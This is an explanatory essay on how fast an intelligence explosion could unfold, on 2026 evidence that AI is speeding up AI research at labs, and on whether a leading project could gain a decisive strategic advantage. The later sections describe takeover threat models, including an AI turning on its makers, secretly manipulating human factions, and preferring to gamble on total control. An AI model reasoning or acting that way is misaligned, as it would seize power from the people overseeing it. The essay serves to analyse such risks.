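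Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that they would fit more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from extra chips. They estimate that software supplied about half of that progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, an early reasoning model.

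To see which assumption produces these figures, suppose there were no feedback after the initial speed-up, so that software progress stayed 2 to 32 times as fast as before. Three years of AI progress would fit into one year whenever the speed-up was above 6, and ten years whenever it was above 20. The last column below uses the same distribution of speed-ups as the simulation.

| Progress | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
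|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback makes almost no difference to the odds. Simulation runs in which progress slows down seem to offset those in which it keeps accelerating. The feedback matters for short bursts, and only runs with feedback fit ten years of progress into four months.

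The headline result depends mostly on the initial speed-up, for which there is little evidence. When five AI researchers were asked directly, their estimates averaged a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total was 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold, the product of a 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers and a 5.5-fold gain from having them think 30 times as fast. Speed helps more because faster researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

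The middle value of *r* comes from a long series of adjustments to an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden double that estimate because more efficient training also makes models smarter, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They then cut it to 3 because there would be no new chips for experiments, to 1.7 because some methods work only at ever larger scales, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but several are guesses. Without the doubling, the other adjustments would give a value well below 1.

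Davidson and Houlden tested some of the simulation's simplifications in two variants. In one, the company could spend part of its software gains on shorter training runs, which barely changed the results. In the other, AI sped up research gradually before it could do all of it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent in this variant, but they also gave it a higher *r* and more distant limits.

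### A large speed-up without lasting acceleration

Automation can bring a burst of rapid progress even if *r* is below 1, as in the earlier example of a tenfold jump. The simulation's assumptions show how much software could improve in such a burst.

Take an adjusted *r* of 0.6, an eightfold initial speed-up, and the simulation's middle value for parallel labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, counted by how much it adds to AI labour. The first doubling after automation therefore takes 11 days. Each later doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, so the explosion is fizzling from its first day. It still takes 15 doublings before the pace is back to where it started. By then about 18 months have passed and software is some 33,000 times better, which would have taken almost four years at the old pace. (This ignores the ceiling,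 which would slow things down sooner.)

People inside the company might not care much that this is mathematically a slowdown, because they will still reach superintelligence if it lies within those 15 doublings.

### How high the ceiling is

An intelligence explosion could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several possible reasons. The best possible neural network may use a chip much less efficiently than some design nobody has thought of, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may contain too little about some skills. A flaw in the initial system could also keep an AI from improving further, so explosions that started from different systems could end at different levels of intelligence.

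Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training would have to become to match human learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of a hundred.

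Davidson and Houlden then argue that the brain is also far from the limit. It has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, assuming one a second. A language model of that size would train on vastly more data, and the scaling laws for such models imply that the brain's design could reach the same ability with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Better teaching material might contribute a further factor of 3 to 300, and removing the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions, another 3 to 100. Multiplying these and a few similar gains gives a range of 10^4 to 10^14, but they lower the top to 10^10 because some of the gains probably overlap.

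Together, the two parts give a range of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has been growing about tenfold a year, so this range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

They acknowledge that this is the weakest part of the simulation. It multiplies a list of guesses, and rules for training today's language models may have little relevance to brains. The largest historical efficiency gain they found was about a hundredfold over three years, for matching GPT-2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. But human brains learn from far less data than current models use, so a limit just above today's software would be surprising.

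### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models coding and research taste separately in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The model measures the time from the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. The project defines a superintelligence as an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

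This forecast starts from an earlier point than Davidson and Houlden's, because the automated coder may still need people with good research taste. It also allows for growth in the number of chips.

Once coding is automated, experiments become the bottleneck, and better research taste is the main way to get more out of each experiment. With better taste alone, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last in the middle case, but the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before.

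Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, gave these odds in December 2025:

| Automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

He shifted his estimate towards faster takeoffs mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which he thinks could matter within a few years. His figures imply a 40 percent chance that the transition takes more than three years or never finishes.

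The AI Futures Project revised the model in 2026 to simulate training runs explicitly, because a software improvement helps only after the company has trained a model with it. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's analysis. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, also worried about steps that must happen in sequence and that no model includes, so in a quarter of his simulations he allowed at least six months between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, which is still short of superintelligence. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology permits, with no government slowing it down.

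The start date of an intelligence explosion is even less certain than its duration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one assumption about time horizons could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the model, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's scenario work with Lifland, suspects that a late start could bring an even faster one, because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

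### What "days" would require

Davidson and Houlden quote a rough yardstick for comparing speeds from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimates that a millionfold rise in effective compute, about six years of progress at the recent rate, could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones that think four times as fast. If superintelligence requires that much progress, getting there through software alone would take twelve years' worth of software progress.

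| Pace of software progress, compared with recent years | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 years |
| 8 times | 18 months |
| 32 times | 4.5 months |
| 440 times | 10 days |

The pace is constant in each row. Acceleration would shorten the times, and worsening returns would lengthen them.

A modest initial speed-up is enough for a takeoff of several years, even with *r* somewhat below 1, as long as software has enough room to improve. A takeoff of months requires either an initial speed-up near the top of the simulated range or an *r* that stays well above 1 for many doublings. Training runs would also have to shrink to weeks, and experiments would have to be small enough not to delay progress.

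Reaching superintelligence in ten days would require a pace about 14 times the highest initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden consider. There would be no time for even one three-month training run, so the AI would have to improve itself through changes that take effect within hours, such as new post-training or direct edits to its weights. These changes would have to keep producing gains until the AI reached superintelligence. Its experiments would have to finish in minutes, and nobody could stop to look at the results.

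One way this could become less far-fetched is through a single discovery instead of a long chain of improvements. If an AI found a method that trained models with a thousandth of the compute, a three-month run would take about two hours on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a new paradigm like this could beat their estimates, which they extrapolate from ordinary progress. Their growth model can't be used to estimate how likely such a discovery is.

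The other is a burst lasting days at the end of a longer acceleration. In the 19-month series, the first 15 doublings take all but about the last ten days, and the equation puts every later doubling in those ten days. Software would already be about 33,000 times better when they began. Anyone with access to the company's systems would have had more than a year to notice the acceleration, although people outside might have seen little of it.

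Even if an intelligence explosion took months or years, a legislature or an army would have little time to respond. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring the advances that used to take humans a decade.

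## How strong the feedback is in 2026

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't yet help AI research enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from a rough calculation of how much a better model would have to add to research for AI progress to keep speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs.

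### The 15 percent threshold

Their condition for this self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1*

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number, the returns to research effort (*r*), at about 1. The third number is how much a model improves when its algorithms do. Across past models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or by 15 points for each tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms help exactly as much as extra compute.

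The second number therefore has to exceed

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

This means that a model scoring one ECI point higher must raise total research effort by about 15 percent to keep progress at the same pace. One more point takes algorithms that are roughly 15 percent more efficient, and with an *r* of 1, researchers need about 15 percent more effort to make the next such gain as quickly. If the improved model adds more effort than that, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

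For a rough idea of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. For the end of the period they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. On a logarithmic scale, that makes

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

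or about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to grow almost twelvefold.

### How far the inputs could be wrong

The result depends heavily on how quickly algorithms have been improving, because *r* depends on that rate. The table shows the threshold for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort triples each year.

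| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, because companies have begun to use so much AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains haven't sped up to match, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

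Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains work only in ever larger training runs. If that is right, the 6.5 figure is too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms raised capability only half as much as extra compute does, the threshold would be about 31 percent.

The 9 percent figure has the weakest support, since Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging such effects.

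Even an accurate survey would measure only people's productivity, but research also needs chips for experiments. Suppose human labour makes up a third of research effort and compute can partly replace it (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Making people four times as productive would then raise research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

The 9 percent figure is also an average over 16 points, while the condition concerns the next point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research work. As companies spend more on AI labour, each improvement in the AI also affects a larger part of the research.

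### Naam's case that the feedback is much too weak

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is wider. In a guest post in September 2026, he used a model of the feedback to estimate that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very quickly, and he accepts that it is already superhuman in some fields where a computer can check every answer.

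A second method that Cunningham and colleagues describe can produce a gap of the same size. They treat the AI workforce as

*C^γ K*

where *C* is capability, *K* is the compute used to run AI researchers, and *γ* (gamma) measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. One extra ECI point then raises research effort by *γ* times the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Existing estimates imply a *γ* of about 0.15 to 0.3, and companies don't publish the share. If it were 10 percent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, which is 5 to 10 times too little.

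If *γ* is 0.3, a company would reach the threshold once it spent about half its research budget on running AI. If *γ* is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall just short. The estimates of *γ* combine two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models, so we can't tell from them which value is closer to the truth.

Naam's most striking evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, sorted by how long a person would need for them. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, their time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of three hours. Naam extrapolates a horizon of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,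 16 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but doesn't think this explains such a large gap.

These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone. If a day's work consisted of 32 such short tasks and a model had an independent 86 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would complete fewer than one day in a hundred without help. The figures are much weaker evidence about how much AI speeds people up, because a researcher who has to step in on one short task in seven can get far more done than one who does all seven.

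Attempts to have AI do research by itself suggest the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which draws on four such attempts, too few to estimate a success rate, and finds weaknesses in both research taste and execution. They also cite a 2025 study by Si and co-authors in which AI's ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with people's, so coming up with ideas may be less of an obstacle than carrying them out.

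Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since sided with Naam because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026, and that AI research similarly rewards persistence and broad skill. His comparison shows how quickly AI can gain an ability, but a computer can check a formal proof in minutes, while testing a new training method may require a large and expensive run.

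### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies have better data than anyone outside, though they choose what to publish. Every figure below is self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
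| Research decisions where Claude beat Anthropic's researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude leads | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The amount of code a company writes is a poor guide to the pace of its research, because AI makes code easy to produce and the company may not need much of it. The comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring research taste, but choosing the better next step is only part of planning a research programme.

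Anthropic's index of research led by Claude counts work that the AI completes with only high-level human supervision, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that Claude completed no research tasks fully autonomously in the same data. If the 26 percent of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the index alone isn't enough to work out the total speed-up.

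OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This helps explain why the claim can be consistent with the 15-minute horizon, which counts only work done without help.

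### Whether AI progress has sped up

If the feedback were strong, capability should eventually start to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, so it could have come from one good idea without AI doing much of the research.

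The public results of 2026 showed less sign of a further acceleration. According to Epoch AI's figures from September, the best ECI score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is close to that trend.

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models.

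The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

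METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was ambiguous. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder but defended them, saying the details would help others go faster.

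*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this, because a company can also buy compute for experiments and for running AIs that do research. If progress doubled only because these other uses of compute grew quickly, it would slow again when they stopped growing.

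### Twice as fast is not yet self-sustaining

Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must plausibly be automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

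Anthropic's public position changed within three months. In August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed a factor of 2.

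On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing the model's abilities and risks) that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. A day later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the system card covers one model, while the filing relies on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

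This threshold is easier to meet than the one in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Suppose growth in staff and chips would by itself improve algorithms at some steady rate, and every gain leads, through better AI researchers, to another gain half as large. The total is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

so progress eventually settles at twice the rate it would have had without AI's help. The feedback has only half the strength it would need to sustain itself, and if staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow down. With a strength of 0.9, the same sum gives ten times the rate. An AI company could therefore go very much faster without ever reaching a self-sustaining acceleration. But a doubled pace is also what an early stage of one would look like, so METR's result fits either case.

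The newest staff reports suggest a stronger effect than the 9 percent figure. In informal chat polls at Anthropic, employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If that meant a doubling of research effort, the feedback would be above the 15 percent threshold as long as the internal model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If labour were only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be under 1.5 points. However, the polls recorded only staff impressions and are not reliable enough to base a forecast on.

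### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a gradual change from coding assistants to systems that develop AI on their own, but they disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use.

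These numbers don't represent the whole field. The interviewers found the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement, related workshops and personal recommendations, and people who already took the subject seriously probably had more reason to accept. The interviews also took place before most of the changes shown in the companies' figures.

In a pilot forecast that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster said 8 percent. If ECI scores keep rising in step with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies growth 1.9 times as fast at one company after little more than a year. That is well short of three times, but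 it suggests that the 8 percent forecast was too low.

The METR report surprised some specialists too. According to the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. In 2018, Paul Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. That post puts the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, in disagreement with the AI Futures Project. These forecasters follow the field closely, but most are reacting to the same few data points from one company.

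### Measurements that would show the threshold had been crossed

The missing number in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is how much more research gets done with a slightly better model. A company could estimate it by randomly assigning older and newer models to its teams. If the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1, which is a wide spread, the company would need roughly 700 tasks with each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent difference. About 27 tasks with each would be enough if the models were five ECI points apart, because the threshold implies a more than twofold difference at that distance. The tasks should include choosing and running experiments, since a test of coding alone would miss the time spent waiting for chips.

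Outsiders could narrow the estimate with data that companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how companies split research spending among people, experiments and running AI, how much compute was used to train models since 2024, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show how much progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report figures like these in a standard form.

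The most direct test would be for a company to fix the staff and compute for one part of its research, let the AI working on it improve, and measure how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If each doubling took less time than the last, the feedback in that part would be above the threshold. The company would have to continue through several doublings and repeat the test in other parts of its research, because a temporary speedup would also shorten the doublings until the easy gains ran out.

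## Decisive strategic advantage and the lead it requires

If AI research at one company began to accelerate by itself, its rivals would probably be only months behind. Whether the company or its AI could then take control depends on how large a lead those months would give them and how large a lead they would need.

Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder could be an AI pursuing its own aims or the people in charge of an obedient one. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, lists what he thinks would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else: a fast takeoff, and anything that slows the spread of ideas or makes it easier for the leader to stay ahead.

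### What counts as decisive

A company can dominate a market without being able to dominate the world, because governments can still tax it, regulate it or send in the police. Military superiority is closer to a decisive strategic advantage, but a country with the strongest armed forces may still be unwilling to accept the losses and expense of conquering its rivals.

AI could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that the copies of a very capable AI might work for many owners. If one company's model did most of the world's work but millions of customers directed it, the copies would often compete with one another, as employees of rival firms do now. New technologies have usually spread among many owners like this.

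An AI could also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not to rule. If it acted too early, it might kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), calls enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society a "major strategic advantage". He notes that an AI which turns on its makers may not be trying to rule at all. Its goal may only be more freedom to act, or protection from stronger AIs. Ruling is probably harder than destroying because a ruler might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests.

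Using a decisive strategic advantage could produce a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A government or an AI with the advantage could choose not to create a singleton, and a singleton could also form by agreement without anyone first having the advantage.

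*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test, under which an actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. With a disease that killed 99 percent of people and spared a chosen few, a terrorist group might pass this test, but a democracy would not. The test helps predict what a particular government would do. Bostrom's definition is safer for judging the danger, because a coup could give a capability that today's leaders would never use to leaders who might use it.

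### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, it remained into the 1950s the only country with both practical weapons and the means to deliver them.

Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic technology under an international body. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that America's allies could easily outvote his own, which would have secured American dominance for a generation.

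It is less clear whether the monopoly would have been enough to win. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* thinks the Americans could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons they had and kept the country off balance while they built more. Another replies that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. It had a good air force and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second commenter seems right about the first year or two, when there were very few bombs. Even later, destroying Soviet cities would not have given the Americans control of the country.

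The United States' lead of about four years in atomic weapons didn't produce world domination, partly because the lead may have been too small and partly because the people who had it didn't want to use it that way. Grace notes that a small group involved in the bomb project would have found it much harder to take over than the United States, which was a large fraction of the world.

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might be less reluctant to use it than people would be. Bostrom argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage, such as our dislike of risking everything on an even bet, don't apply to artificial systems. Suppose an AI wants as many resources as possible and values twice as many exactly twice as much. If it expects to get a tenth of the world's resources by sharing power, it will prefer to try for total control whenever the chance of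 success is above 10 percent, even if failure means its destruction. Nobody knows whether training would produce an AI with aims like these, but one that had them would find a much smaller lead worth using.

### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century are the usual examples of a tiny force defeating an enormous one. Cortés and Pizarro each started with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* argues that this was not a fluke, since it happened twice.

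The Spaniards had more than steel, guns and horses on their side. They brought diseases to which they were largely immune and the local people were not, and they took rulers hostage. Many local people who resented the empires joined them, wrongly expecting to keep a favoured position afterwards. Without those allies the invaders would have been hopelessly outnumbered, so the conquests don't show that a few hundred people with better weapons can defeat millions.

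Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied in the same discussion that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one of them or secretly manipulates events, and ends up in charge. That seems right, and it means a small AI project could win without first building an economy or an army larger than everyone else's.

However, the conquerors faced opponents who had never met anything like them. Spain had no comparable success against France or England, whose soldiers had the same kinds of weapons and knew what a Spanish army could do. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the opponents as well as the holder. Technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, according to the EA Forum entry. Governments that have had powerful AI of their own for a few years would be harder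 to surprise than the Aztecs or the Incas.

### What a four-month lead becomes

Suppose two identical AI projects follow the same growth curve, one starts four months before the other, and neither learns anything from the other. The gap in time then stays at four months, but the gap in capability depends on the shape of the curve. If growth is exponential, the leader is always the same number of times as capable as its rival. With slower growth the ratio shrinks towards 1. With singular growth (the kind whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date) it widens, as

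*capability ratio = ((T + L) / T)^(1/(n−1))*

where *T* is the time the leader's equation has left before infinity, *L* is the lead and *n* is the growth exponent.

Chan and colleagues' 17-month example has an *n* of 1.39 and reaches infinity after 19 months. With a four-month lead, the ratio rises from (23/19)^2.56 ≈ 1.6 at the start to (6/2)^2.56 ≈ 17 when two months remain. The table compares this curve with two others with the same growth rate at month 0.

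| Months from the start | *n* = 0.7 (slower than exponential) | *n* = 1 (exponential) | *n* = 1.39 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 17 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 18 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 62 |

This is why Ord lists a greater chance of a winner-take-all outcome among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. According to Grace, Bostrom similarly argues that if a takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

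The largest ratios come from the part of the curve where the equation is least believable. Allowing for training runs alone would shrink them considerably. With continuous feedback, a project six months ahead would be about 150 times as capable as its rival at month 18. If the AI researchers improve only every three months, when a new model is ready, the ratio is less than 4 at month 18 and doesn't reach 17 until month 30. The lead can also disappear if software has a ceiling. The follower reaches it four months after the leader, and the two are then equal again unless the leader has done something irreversible in the meantime.

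Capability in this calculation means software efficiency, so a ratio of 17 means the leader can run about 17 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. That doesn't make it 17 times as powerful, and a rival with 17 times as many chips could run just as many researchers. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a 17-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had had Astra while everyone else had GPT-5, its lead would have been extremely valuable, but it is hard to see how it would have let OpenAI overpower the world's governments. The same lead in points might matter more at a higher level of ability, where it could mean that only the leader's systems can design a new weapon.

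*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that a superintelligence would need experiments, prototypes, raw materials and factories before it could challenge governments, and that no amount of thinking removes the time these take. If the leader's AI designs a weapon four months before its rival's AI does, and each side needs two years to build it, the leader will have the weapon for only four months before its rival does. By then the leader's AI will have designed something better, but that will also have to be built. A lead in software is most dangerous when the AI can use it through things that already exist, such as computers, money and people willing to help.

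### Whether one project could outgrow the world

Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 debate was largely about whether one project could improve faster than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let an AI do so with little need for trade. Hanson thought useful innovations were too small and scattered for any project to discover them all, so a project that worked alone would fall behind those that traded with each other.

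According to Grace, Hanson saw the disagreement as one about architecture, meaning design choices that affect a whole system. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one such choice make a huge difference compared with other reasonable ones, and he found that getting lots of details right mattered much more.

The history of language models since then partly supports each of them. One architecture, the transformer, turned out to matter enormously, but the Google researchers who invented it published it, and within a few years every serious competitor was using it. The owners of the best models also depend on chips, electricity and money from the wider economy, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team building a superintelligence in secret.

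Christiano quantified Hanson's side of the argument in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*. Small groups with a new technology usually sell it or lose their lead, because the rest of the world does more research than they can. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to increase its productivity roughly 10,000-fold to outcompete the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

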